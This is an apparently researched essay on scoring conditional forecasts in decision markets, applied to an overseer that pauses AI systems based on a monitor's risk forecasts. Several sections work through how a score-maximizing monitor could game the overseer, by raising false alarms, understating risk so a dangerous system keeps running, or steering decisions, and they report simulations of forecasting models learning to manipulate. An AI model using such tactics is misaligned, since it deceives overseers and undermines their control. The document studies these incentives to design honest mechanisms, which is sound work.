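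A projection can fail because its scenario did not come true or because the models were wrong. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tested for these two causes separately. They first checked the scenarios, and the real value fell between the two assumed values for 14 of the 19 pairs of assumptions they could check. They could not check assumptions about measures such as distancing, because they found no good data on how far people complied. Variants that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant 22 weeks into the projections, on average.

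To test the models, they dropped the weeks after such a variant took over, then kept only the one or two scenarios in each round that came closest to reality. This left 31% of the original material. For these weeks:

- The teams' combined 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for a typical single model.
- On a score that penalises both misses and wide ranges, the combined projections of cases did 46% better than simply assuming no change. They did 48% worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which mostly had newer data.
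- The combined projections identified the direction of the trend 43% of the time, against 33% for guessing, but caught only 24% of increases.

Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that picking the closest scenarios in hindsight gives the projections an advantage over ordinary forecasts. Those scenarios gave the best results in only 24 of 42 comparisons, though they should have given the best results if the models were sound. In one round, some models gave very different projections depending on how immunity faded, even with its average duration and minimum level held fixed. A scenario that seems precise can therefore still leave modellers a lot of room to interpret it differently.

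Howerton and colleagues note that the contrast between scenarios with and without an intervention is what matters for a decision about it, but they did not test this contrast. Health officials nevertheless used such contrasts when they recommended updated boosters for a wide range of ages in September 2022.

Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models later with the assumptions that came true, which would make it easier to distinguish errors in the models from errors in the scenarios. An overseer could do the same with a monitor's model after a pause, entering how long the pause lasted and how users behaved. Over many pauses, this would test the model's estimates of the treated risk, but it wouldn't show what would have happened if the paused systems had kept running.

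## Scoring forecasts when only one action is tried

When a conditional forecast leads to a pause, no outcome can test the forecast for leaving the system running, even though the pause was based on it. A monitor that maximizes only its score can therefore set that forecast to whatever value leads to the action most convenient for its score.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a conditional forecast as a table with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. A decision rule uses the table to choose an action or to assign a probability to each action. The overseer's trigger is a deterministic decision rule that depends only on the "keep running" row. In a decision market, traders revise the table one after another, and the decision maker applies the rule to the final version. Hanson proposed such markets in 1999,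 with refunds for bets on the actions not taken, but did not analyze the traders' incentives.

### Running down the better option

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analyzed this problem in 2010. Boeken and colleagues adapt one of their examples, in which a decision maker chooses between an action that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time, and always takes the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the 50% action, whose outcome is as unpredictable as possible, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better action and 25% for the worse one, the decision maker takes the worse action. The false 20% forecast is then never tested, and the correct 25% forecast has an expected loss of about 0.19.

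A market has the same weakness in a slightly different form, because it pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. In Chen and colleagues' example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast. Market prices put solar's chance of making a profit at two thirds and wind's at two fifths. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is only one third and that the figure for wind is right. If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also cuts the wind price to zero, the company invests in solar, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar price. The company then has a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%.

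The trader in this example profits by steering the company towards the action whose price was most wrong. The trader doesn't care about solar power or own shares in it.

### False alarms that cost nothing

Suppose a system's risk is 5% if it keeps running and 0.25% if it is paused. If the monitor reports both numbers honestly, the overseer leaves the system running, and the monitor's expected Brier loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The monitor can lower this loss by reporting a risk of 11% for the running system, which leads the overseer to pause it. The score then depends only on the forecast for the paused system, which the monitor reported correctly, so its expected loss is about 0.0025.

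Conditional forecasts remove the circularity at the threshold, but they reduce the penalty for this kind of deliberate exaggeration. A monitor that gave a single unconditional forecast of 10% for the same system would have an expected loss of 0.012, mostly because its forecast would be too high. With a conditional forecast, the exaggeration is in the forecast for the action that isn't tried, which is never checked against an outcome.

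A pause makes harm rare and therefore easy to predict, so the monitor scores best by triggering a pause for every system with any risk at all. Any forecast from 10% to 100% triggers a pause, so the overseer learns nothing from the number, and the company can never run its system.

When an intervention makes the outcome harder to predict, the bias can instead favor forecasts that prevent the intervention. Suppose the overseer pauses a system only if the forecast shows that a pause would cut the risk by at least 10 percentage points, and a system has a 90% risk if it runs and a 45% risk if paused. An honest forecast leads to a pause, and the monitor's expected loss is 0.2475. If the monitor falsely claims that the risk is 90% either way, the system keeps running and the monitor's expected loss is only 0.09, even though a pause would have halved the risk.

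### Why an ordinary score cannot prevent this

Othman and Sandholm proved that with a deterministic decision rule, no payment formula can make complete honesty an expert's only best policy. Suppose two monitors agree that a paused system has a 2% risk, but one believes the running risk is 15% and the other believes it is 80%. Because they agree on the paused risk, they expect the same payment for any report that leads to a pause. If such a report is best for one monitor, it is equally good for the other, even though it can't match both monitors' beliefs. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every action always has some chance of being taken.

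Othman and Sandholm found a worse problem in markets where the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast. Traders may gain by lying about the best action itself, even if they think only about the current trade. The solar example works with any strictly proper score, because these scores pay a positive expected amount for correcting a wrong price and nothing for leaving a right one alone. So whenever the best action has the right price and another action has the wrong one, a trader earns nothing by being honest but can expect a profit from steering the decision to the other action.

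Boeken and colleagues' second theorem shows that even the forecast for the action taken, which can be checked against what happens, can be false. It covers ordinary scoring rules applied to that forecast, with no restriction on how the overseer responds. It requires only that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one, which is true of the Brier score. The proof constructs an overseer who takes the action whose outcome is easy to predict after the slightly wrong forecast, and the other action after the correct one.

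Such an overseer need not be unusual. Suppose the overseer considers a pause worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to 1% or less. For the system with a risk of 40% if it runs and 2% if it is paused, the overseer leaves it running after an honest forecast, and the expected loss is 0.24. If the monitor instead forecasts a 1% risk under a pause, the overseer pauses the system and the expected loss is 0.0197, of which the false forecast contributes only 0.0001.

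The theorem also covers overseers who act at random, as long as every action always has some chance of being chosen. If the overseer in this example did the opposite of what the rule required 5% of the time, the honest forecast would have an expected loss of 0.229 and the false one 0.031, so randomness alone does not make honest forecasts score best. Some scores designed around one known decision rule fall outside the theorem, and some of those do not require random actions.

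### Dividing by the probability

Chen and colleagues' remedy combines random action with a change to the payments. The decision maker gives every action a positive probability and scores the forecast for the action taken as follows:

payment = ordinary score / probability of taking that action

To see why this works, add up the expected payment over all actions:

expected payment = sum of [probability of action × (expected ordinary score / probability of action)]

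= sum of expected ordinary scores

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total score as if the decision maker had taken every action and scored every row of the table. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by changing the decision.

Suppose the overseer follows the trigger 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. For the system with an untreated risk of 5%, the monitor's expected losses are now:

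| Reported risk if running | Fixed trigger, ordinary score | 1% random action, divided score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (honest) | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| 11% (false alarm) | 0.0025 | 0.0536 |

The false alarm now costs the monitor 0.0036, which is the square of its six-point exaggeration.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones worth proportionately more.

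Chen and colleagues also prove that every strictly proper arrangement for a market has this general form. Part of the payment may depend on the forecast alone, but the decision maker must divide the part that depends on the outcome by the probability of the action. Exceptions exist for a single expert, where some forecasts can rule out an action. However, arbitrarily close to each such forecast is one that does not, and they doubt that the exceptions are useful.

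Traders don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that none will be zero. The overseer can therefore read the final forecast, choose the probabilities and then pay the traders accordingly.

The guarantee covers only traders who think no further than the current trade. A trader who plans ahead may mislead others and profit from correcting them later, as in any prediction market. Under standard assumptions, ordinary markets still gather all the traders' information in the long run. Chen and colleagues extend this result to decision markets only for cases where what a trader knows about one action reveals nothing about the others, and they leave the remaining cases open. That condition is unlikely to hold for a pause, since a fault that makes a running system dangerous usually leaves some danger after a pause too.

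### What the tests cost

A safety overseer who tests at random must sometimes knowingly leave a dangerous system running. If the system has a 40% risk when left running, a 1% chance of leaving it running raises the overall risk from 2% to 2.38%. Because that chance is only 1%, the score for the forecast of what happens if the system is left running is also multiplied by 100.

| Chance that the system runs anyway | Overall risk of harm | Multiplier for the running forecast |
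|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 10 |
| 1% | 2.38% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2.04% | 1,000 |

Rarer tests cause less harm overall, but each test still adds 38 percentage points of risk. At a 1% chance of testing, the overseer would expect about one additional incident and between two and three tests of the running forecast for every 263 dangerous systems. The theorem requires only that the probability of a test is never zero, so the overseer can test the systems that look most dangerous less often, but the multipliers for those systems would then be even larger.

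Large multipliers make the monitor's pay erratic. When the system has a 1% chance of running, an honest monitor has an expected loss of 0.26. In a typical month the overseer pauses the system, no harm occurs and the monitor loses almost nothing. In the rare month when the system runs, the monitor loses 16 if there is no harm and 36 if there is. The theory assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment, but few people would at these odds.

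Shrinking all the payments would reduce the largest fine but leave the monitor little reason to investigate carefully. Suppose the overseer fines the monitor $1,000 for each unit of Brier loss, so that an error of 10 percentage points costs an average of $10. With a multiplier of 100, the largest possible fine rises from $1,000 to $100,000. If the overseer brings it back to $1,000 by cutting the rate to $10 per unit, the same error costs an average of 10 cents.

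Because the division makes payments grow as the tests become rarer, a false report has the same expected cost however rare they are. This helps with the objection to rare lotteries that a manipulator risks very little if bets seldom count. A company with millions at stake may still be willing to pay that cost.

### Keeping a promise to take the worse action

Chen and colleagues concede that a decision maker's promise to risk taking an action it knows to be undesirable is "possibly noncredible". By the time of the draw, the overseer already has the forecast and believes the system has a 40% chance of causing serious harm. If the draw selects "keep running", the only remaining benefit of obeying it is to keep future forecasts honest, and few officials would want to defend their decision on that basis after an accident.

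An overseer who sometimes ignores the random draw can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose the overseer announces a 1% chance of running any system with a forecast of 10% or more, but runs the system only half the time when the draw requires it. For a system with an untreated risk of 5%, an honest report still has an expected loss of 0.05, while a false report of 11% now has an expected loss of 0.028. The false report has the lower expected loss unless the overseer honours at least about 93% of these draws.

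Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether the overseer was keeping its promise to follow a random draw. A single pause looks the same whether the system had a 1% chance of running or none, and a monitor might wait years to see a draw that let it run. If an independent body made the draws in public, outsiders could at least see when the overseer ignored one. But the overseer could still pause the system despite the draw, and in an emergency it probably would.

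The score also divides by the probability of choosing the action that was taken, so that probability must be known. Boeken and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a decision maker who doesn't know it can estimate it while keeping the score proper. A committee that weighs each case on its merits has no such probability. The remedy therefore suits frequent, reversible decisions with modest harms, such as whether to restrict a minor feature for a day, much better than the decisions for which safety triggers matter most.

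### Contracts that pay 100 to one

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, build the same incentives into contracts, which are more familiar to traders than tables of probabilities. Each contract names an action and an outcome. It pays 1 divided by the probability of choosing that action if both occur, and nothing otherwise. They prove that for any given change to the forecast, traders expect the same profit as under Chen and colleagues' scores, and that no other fixed payout has this property.

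If a system has a 40% untreated risk of harm and a 1% chance of running, a contract that pays $100 if it runs and causes harm should cost 40 cents, because that happens 0.4% of the time. Unlike in Hanson's design, the buyer gets no refund if the overseer pauses the system, and so loses the 40 cents in the other 99.6% of cases.

The average profit is the same in both versions, but different people bear the risk. In the scoring version, a trader who makes a forecast worse may owe the organiser a large multiple of the usual penalty. In the contract version, traders can lose no more than they paid, and the organiser has to fund the $100 payouts. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes an insurance mechanism that passes the organiser's risk to a third party.

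Money matters less if the forecasters are AI systems and the scores are used only to train them. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used strictly proper decision scores to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. If such agents advised a real overseer, the random tests would still have to be carried out in the real world.

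### Do traders manipulate in practice?

The incentive to steer a decision is subtle, and traders may not notice it. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested this in two online experiments. Each round had two urns of 100 balls, each containing either 32 or 68 black balls. A computer was set up to try to draw a black ball, but it had no information about the urns' contents. The participants knew the contents and traded in a market for each urn that forecast the chance of drawing black.

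The first experiment had 398 participants, each trading alone with an automated market maker for eight rounds. The computer chose an urn in one of several ways:

- Under the deterministic rule, it chose the urn with the higher price.
- Under the probabilistic rule, it was more likely to choose the urn with the higher price, but might choose either.
- In two comparison groups, it ignored the prices, and either tossed a coin or drew from both urns.

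To provoke manipulation, the experimenters excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules, displayed the expected payoffs on the screen, and made manipulation about five times as profitable as honesty on average. When manipulation could pay, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points if the computer drew from both urns, and almost 6 points higher under the deterministic and probabilistic rules. When manipulation could not pay, there was no significant difference.

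The effect on decisions was small. The urn with fewer black balls had the higher price 21.8% of the time under the deterministic rule and 21.5% under the probabilistic rule, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both urns. But under the probabilistic rule the computer often chose against the prices, so it made the wrong choice 40.2% of the time. Teschner and colleagues conclude that randomising did more harm than the manipulation it was meant to prevent.

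This is weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues' remedy than it appears. Teschner and colleagues describe voiding the market for the urn not chosen, but they do not describe the larger payments for unlikely choices that make honest forecasting profitable. They seem to have tested random action without those payments. Their rule was also far more random than necessary. With the same prices and only a 1% chance of overriding them, the computer would have been wrong about 22% of the time.

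In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, under either the deterministic rule or a coin toss. A trader who pushed down the price of the better urn risked losing money to a partner who pushed it back up. Pricing errors were 0.6 points lower under the deterministic rule, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. But the standard error was 5 points, so the data are also compatible with an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

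None of the participants had a stake in which urn the computer chose. Teschner and colleagues describe the evidence on traders who do have such a stake as mixed. In some experiments manipulators could not distort prices, and in others they fooled observers. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) adds that much of the evidence for the accuracy of ordinary prediction markets comes from markets that strictly limit how much each person can bet. Without such a limit, a well-funded trader may be able to keep a price out of line with the evidence for some time.

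Real traders exploit deadlines. The American Civics Exchange, which ran markets on political outcomes, awarded prizes based on prices it froze once a month. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the freeze, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time on the final day. An overseer could do the same, but an unpredictable close can itself distort conditional prices, as it did in the second coin market.

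### Organisations that decide by market

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), citing Othman and Sandholm, says that making real decisions with such markets "generally appears to be a hard problem". Companies that run prediction markets typically let managers make the final decision, which gives traders less control but leaves the probability of each action unknown.

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in software on a blockchain. Its members usually vote on proposals, but some DAOs let markets decide. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reports great interest among DAOs in replacing some votes with conditional markets, and names Butter as one project that has built them. As in Hanson's design, forecasts for rejected proposals go untested. The paper also warns that a few people may determine the details of a market even when members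 approve it in a routine vote. For a safety trigger, those details would include how harm and a pause are defined.

*DAOs of Collective Intelligence* (2024) examines one such organisation, MetaDAO, which struggled to pass enough proposals to act efficiently and so moved away from full decentralisation. According to the study, market-based decisions are well suited to MetaDAO's main aim, raising the value of its token, but debatable for other purposes. A token's price gives traders a quick and continuous measure of success. Serious accidents are rare and may take months to appear, so traders in an overseer's market would have much less feedback.

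The clearest test of a decision market's forecasts is *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025). Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether the findings of 41 published experiments would hold up if repeated. The traders knew that the organisers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. The findings held up in 83% of the top group and 33% of the bottom group.

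The organisers tested studies at both ends of the price range, so a trader could not keep a false forecast from being tested by making it extreme, whereas a safety trigger prevents tests of exactly the highest forecasts. The organisers could do this because a failed replication harms nobody. Their choice of which studies to test also had no effect on whether a finding was true, so traders had to predict only one outcome for each study. Traders in an overseer's market would have to predict the outcome both with the pause and without it, because the difference is the effect of the pause.

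## Rewarding honest advice without random action

An overseer that refuses to leave dangerous systems running at random can still get honest advice, but it must either ask the monitor for less information or find another way to check the forecasts. Researchers have proposed rewarding the monitor for results, making forecasters compete, scoring many cases together, and scoring forecasts of something the decision can't affect.

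### Paying for the result

The simplest approach is to give the expert a share of the decision's eventual value. Chen and colleagues suggest that the company choosing between solar and wind energy could ask one expert where to invest and offer that expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then has no reason to make the better option look worse, and the company can always follow the advice.

Chen and colleagues generalise this idea to what they call recommendation rules. The expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, the decision maker takes that action, and the expert's payment depends on the prediction and the outcome. Proper scoring rules pay more for some outcomes than others. The Brier score, for example, pays more for predictable ones. A recommendation rule is a proper scoring rule that ranks outcomes in the same order as the decision maker. Chen and colleagues prove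 that one exists exactly when a suitable convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences, which is true for anyone who maximises expected utility.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payment formulas suit such a decision maker. The expert recommends an action and reports m, the utility the overseer should expect from it. The overseer follows the advice and obtains utility u. If the overseer has no private evidence, the formula is, up to a constant,

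payment = f(m)(u − m) + ∫₀ᵐ f(z) dz

where f is positive and increasing.

The formula describes a sale of shares in the overseer's success, each paying u. The expert starts with f(0) free shares and can buy more at a price that rises from zero. After buying everything on offer at prices up to z, the expert holds f(z) shares. An expert who expects each share to pay m should stop buying when the price reaches m. The purchases will have cost m·f(m) − ∫₀ᵐ f(z) dz, and the shares will pay f(m)·u. Subtracting the cost from the payout gives the formula.

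To see why honesty is best, suppose the recommended action is really worth v on average. Reporting m instead of v costs the expert

∫ₘᵛ [f(z) − f(m)] dz

This is positive whether m is too high or too low, because f is increasing. An expert who reports honestly earns ∫₀ᵛ f(z) dz on average, which grows with v because f is positive. The expert therefore does best by recommending the most valuable action and reporting its true value.

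The simplest choice is f(m) = m, which makes the payment mu − m²/2. An honest expert then expects a payment of v²/2, and a report that is off by e lowers that expected payment by e²/2. In the running example, suppose the overseer's utility is 1 if the system runs safely, 0.9 if it is safely paused and 0 if it causes harm.

| Untreated risk | Value of running | Value of pausing | Expected payment for recommending "run" | Expected payment for recommending "pause" |
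|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.898 | 0.451 | 0.403 |
| 40% | 0.600 | 0.882 | 0.180 | 0.389 |

When the untreated risk is 5%, the monitor now does best by recommending that the system keep running, whereas the Brier score rewarded a false alarm. When the risk is 40%, it does best by recommending a pause. The best recommendation switches at about 10.5%, the risk at which a pause becomes worthwhile for this overseer. All payments are between −0.5 and 0.5, so the monitor avoids the very large fines that come with rare random tests.

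The drawback is that the overseer learns much less. If the monitor recommends a pause and reports 0.882, the overseer can work out that the treated risk is 2%. But the untreated risk could be 40% if a pause removes 95% of it, or 20% if a pause removes 90%. The overseer learns the untreated risk only for systems that the monitor recommends running.

Even for the recommended action, the formula rewards the expert only for reporting the expected utility honestly. A running system has an expected utility of 0.98 whether it has a 2% chance of a catastrophe worth 0 or a 4% chance of a minor incident worth 0.5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment formula can strictly reward an expert for distinguishing such cases without sometimes encouraging bad recommendations. Such a reward would again favour predictable actions. In their example, which applies a Brier score to the full prediction,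 an honest expert earns 1 for recommending an action that is certain to end badly, but only 0.1 for recommending the best action if it has ten equally likely outcomes.

Because f must be positive, no expert may profit from the overseer's failure, so a market of experts built on this principle would have to ban short-selling (betting that shares will fall). The overseer also generally cannot pay experts according to how much they change its beliefs, as a prediction market does. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects a positive payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's reward in advance, based on the likely value of that expert's information.

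Paying for results also requires the overseer to assign the result a numerical value. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often struggle to specify their utility, and that the payment can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or can honestly report. Specifying utility is manageable when the only question is whether a defined kind of accident occurred. The risk that the outcome changes the decision maker's wants or reports is more serious if the expert is an AI system powerful enough to influence the people who judge the result.

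Boeken and colleagues show how to obtain a full forecast for the chosen action if the overseer knows that its options differ by some minimum amount. The overseer acts on the monitor's conditional forecast and pays

utility obtained + Δ × (strictly proper score for the action taken)

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the expected utilities of any two actions must differ by more than Δ. The second term is then too small to justify steering the overseer to a worse action, but it still makes an exact forecast for the chosen action strictly best. The forecast for the rejected action remains unchecked.

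In the running example, the gap between the two actions is 0.052 when the untreated risk is 5% and 0.282 when it is 40%, so a Δ of 0.05 is small enough for both. But the gap disappears when the risk is about 10.5%. At 10.3%, running is worth slightly more than pausing, yet with a Brier-based score the monitor's expected reward is about 0.003 higher if it causes a needless pause. This hardly harms the overseer, who can never lose more than Δ this way. A more practical problem is that a small Δ gives the monitor little incentive to be precise. With a Δ of 0.05, an error of ten percentage points lowers its expected reward by only 0.0005.

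### Competing forecasters

Hudson uses two or more forecasters to avoid having to put a number on results. Each submits a full conditional forecast, and the decision maker takes whichever action looks best. Each forecaster's reward is its own score for that action minus the average score of its rivals, so the rewards always add up to zero.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the 90% honestly but falsely claiming that extra care would be even more dangerous. The unit then withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had forecast honestly and the patient had received the care.

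Now suppose one forecaster puts the risk with extra care at 95% and a rival puts it at 20%, which is the true risk. The unit uses the more favourable forecast for each action, so it provides the care. Both forecasters face the same unpredictable outcome, so the variance terms cancel. The false forecast is off by 75 percentage points, so its forecaster expects to lose 0.75², or 0.5625, to the honest one. If both forecasters had claimed 95%, either could have gained that amount by switching to the truth.

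The general proof concerns equilibria, in which no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. It has three steps:

1. An honest forecaster never expects to score worse than its rivals, whatever action the decision maker takes. Since the payments add up to zero, every forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose a forecast makes some action look better than the best action really is. The decision maker then takes an action that someone has overrated. A rival could report the truth about it without changing the decision, because only the more favourable forecast counts, and would expect to earn more than zero. This contradicts the first step.
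3. Suppose someone underrates the best action. A rival could report the truth about it, the decision maker would take it, and the rival would again expect to earn more than zero.

In equilibrium, the decision maker therefore takes the best action and receives an honest forecast for it. Hudson also proves that, among payment formulas that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum contests can achieve this. The method also works with many possible actions. An overseer choosing among 1,000 degrees of restriction could find the best one with about ten comparisons, each between two groups of options.

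A safety overseer may be reluctant to rely on the more favourable forecast. If one monitor puts the untreated risk at 5% and another at 40%, an overseer who does so has to leave the system running. Hudson acknowledges that decision makers may not want to ignore one of the two forecasts, and proves that with two forecasters they can average the forecasts instead, as long as they maximise expected utility or have similarly consistent preferences.

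Averaging the monitors' forecasts doesn't work if the trigger depends only on the untreated risk. Suppose both monitors report 40% for a system whose untreated risk is 5%. Neither can bring the average below 20% alone, so the overseer pauses the system even if one of them tells the truth, and neither gains by doing so. If the overseer instead compares the average forecasts for both actions, one monitor can prevent the pause by exaggerating both the danger of pausing and the safety of running.

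The overseer also learns little from the contest about the action not taken. Suppose the untreated risk is 40% and the overseer uses the lower of two forecasts of it. If both monitors forecast 80%, the overseer pauses the system. One monitor could switch to just under 10%, which would keep the system running. Its forecast would then be off by 30 points and its rival's by 40, so its expected gain would be about 0.07. This rules out 80% as an equilibrium forecast, but the monitors could still agree on any figure from 10% to 70%.

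The same tactic is dangerous when one monitor knows more than the other. Suppose the first monitor knows that the untreated risk is 40%, while the second honestly believes it is 80%. The first expects to gain about 0.07 by claiming that the risk is just under 10%, and the overseer then leaves a dangerous system running. Hudson's theorem excludes this case because it assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. That is a demanding assumption for human experts, who are usually worth consulting together because they know different things. Hudson is less concerned about it when both forecasts come from the same AI model.

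*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a longer preprint of the same paper, tests the contest in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight background variables. A randomly initialised neural network determines the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences favours the actions with the best forecast outcomes. The training process is deliberately set up so that the forecasting model can learn how its forecasts affect the decision, which gives it an opportunity to manipulate that decision.

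The first experiment compared ordinary training with two versions of the contest. In one, the model competed against a fixed copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, it competed against a second forecast from the same model, made with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the chosen actions, because the model learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable ones. But its average accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an initial rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With either version of the contest, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision maker's results kept rising.

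The second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against a copy of itself reduced a model's manipulation about as much as training that gave forecasts no credit for their consequences. Competing against a different forecast reduced it faster and further. Hudson speculates that this version led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The results changed little when the decision maker averaged the forecasts or when training used the Brier score. But two forecasts from one model differ much less than forecasts from two experts with separate evidence, so the experiments hardly test the assumption of equal knowledge.

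### Scoring many cases together

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the bias term of the Brier score, because the variance term rewards manipulation. The overseer can't observe the true probability, but it can estimate the bias from several cases with the same forecast.

With two cases that lead to the same action, the estimate is just the product of the two errors:

estimated bias = (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)

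Here f is the forecast for that action, and each y is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. If the two outcomes are independent and harm has probability p, the average value of the product is (p − f)². For n cases in which the share of harmful outcomes is s, the formula becomes

estimated bias = (s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The first term is too large on average, because chance moves s away from p. The second term corrects for exactly that excess.

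Boeken and colleagues prove that under this kind of score a forecaster does best by being right about every action that might follow the forecast, as long as a correct forecast exists. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is very noisy, provided there are at least two cases for each action. Unlike the random tests, this method doesn't require the overseer to know how likely it was to choose each action.

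The method also works for some unconditional forecasts. Under the gradual trigger with an untreated risk of 40%, the estimated bias averages zero for the self-consistent forecast of 13.8% and 0.0324 for the false forecast of 20% that the Brier score favours, so the honest forecast now scores better. The method doesn't help under the hard trigger, where no correct forecast exists, and the monitor would still announce 10%.

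With conditional forecasts, the method removes the reward for a false alarm but adds no penalty. If the monitor again exaggerates a 5% untreated risk to 11% but reports the treated risk correctly, the overseer pauses the system and the estimated bias averages zero, as it would after an honest report. A monitor that prefers a pause for any other reason could therefore trigger one without penalty.

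The method requires the cases to be independent. Two copies of an AI system that share a hidden fault may both fail or both stay safe. If their outcomes always match, the product of the errors is the ordinary Brier loss, and the incentive to manipulate returns in full. The method therefore suits frequent incidents with separate causes better than rare accidents caused by a common fault.

### Forecasting something the decision can't change

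*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes asking forecasters to predict a proxy, an observable fact that the decision can't affect but that correlates with how well an action will turn out. In the basic design, the proxy is a private signal that the decision maker already has. Forecasters take turns predicting the signal, and each earns the improvement in score of their forecast over the previous one. The decision maker then combines the final forecast with the signal and takes the best action.

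An AI overseer could score a monitor's forecasts against the result of a safety test that it had kept secret. Suppose 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones fail the test. A monitor that knows a system is dangerous should forecast an 80% chance that it fails. The overseer can then pause the system and still score the forecast, because the test result is the same whether or not the system runs.

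The overseer has to know how the proxy relates to the outcome. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal about an action is correct two thirds of the time. If success and failure are equally likely beforehand, a forecaster with one favourable signal should put the chance of success at two thirds, but the chance that the decision maker's signal is also favourable at five ninths. The decision maker can convert the second figure into the first, but an error of one percentage point in the forecast of the signal becomes an error of three points in the chance of success.

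Two other versions are for decision makers with no signal of their own. In the first, an adviser receives a share of the profit for revealing a signal, and the other forecasters predict what it is. In the second, two people report their signals separately and earn more if they agree. A penalty based on earlier tasks is meant to stop them from always giving the same answer. Both versions fail if the participants collude.

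Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the basic version with three learning agents and two possible actions. After about five million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model with access to every signal. The agents' signals were independent of one another given the outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer have not yet tested the method with people.

The main limitation for a safety overseer is that the monitor is rewarded only for information that helps predict the proxy. If the monitor discovers a fault that the secret test can't detect, revealing it doesn't improve the monitor's score. A proxy is therefore most useful when the test detects most of the serious dangers and its errors are random.

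### Experts with a stake in the decision

All these designs assume that the expert cares only about the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts who also benefit from particular decisions. In one example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall instead if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may receive a small kickback from the rental.

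Boutilier's solution is to deduct the expert's private benefit from the payment:

compensation = proper score − expert's benefit from the decision taken

When the expert adds the private benefit back in, only the proper score remains, so the expert again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

If the kickback is $500, the mayor could charge the forecaster $500 for choosing the hall or pay the forecaster $500 for choosing the park. Either removes the bias, and adding a strictly proper score gives the forecaster a reason to be accurate. But a forecaster facing a charge might refuse to take part. Paying $500 for choosing the park is the cheapest way to ensure that the forecaster never does worse by taking part, even if the mayor would otherwise have chosen the hall.

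The deduction requires the decision maker to know what the expert stands to gain. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. This limit falls to δ if the decision maker always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle. Making the score more sensitive to errors limits how far the expert will misreport.

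This can be expensive. Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is between $400 and $600, and assumes $500. The forecaster may then gain up to $100 by changing the decision. A five-point misreport adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss, so the mayor would have to charge $40,000 per unit of loss to make it cost the forecaster $100. Boutilier points out that the score needs to be this sensitive only near the threshold, because farther away only a much larger misreport would change the decision.

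Boutilier's model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event, just as decisions don't affect whether it rains. When a pause does affect the risk, the overseer can instead deduct the expert's private benefit from one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's payments. If the overseer knows the benefit exactly, the expert again gains most by recommending the best action.

If the expert works for the company and would lose $5 million from a pause, the overseer could pay the expert that amount whenever it pauses the system. But compensating companies like this would weaken their incentive to build systems that don't need pausing. Boutilier advises decision makers to choose experts whose interests match their own or whose stakes are small. For a safety overseer, that usually means someone outside the company.

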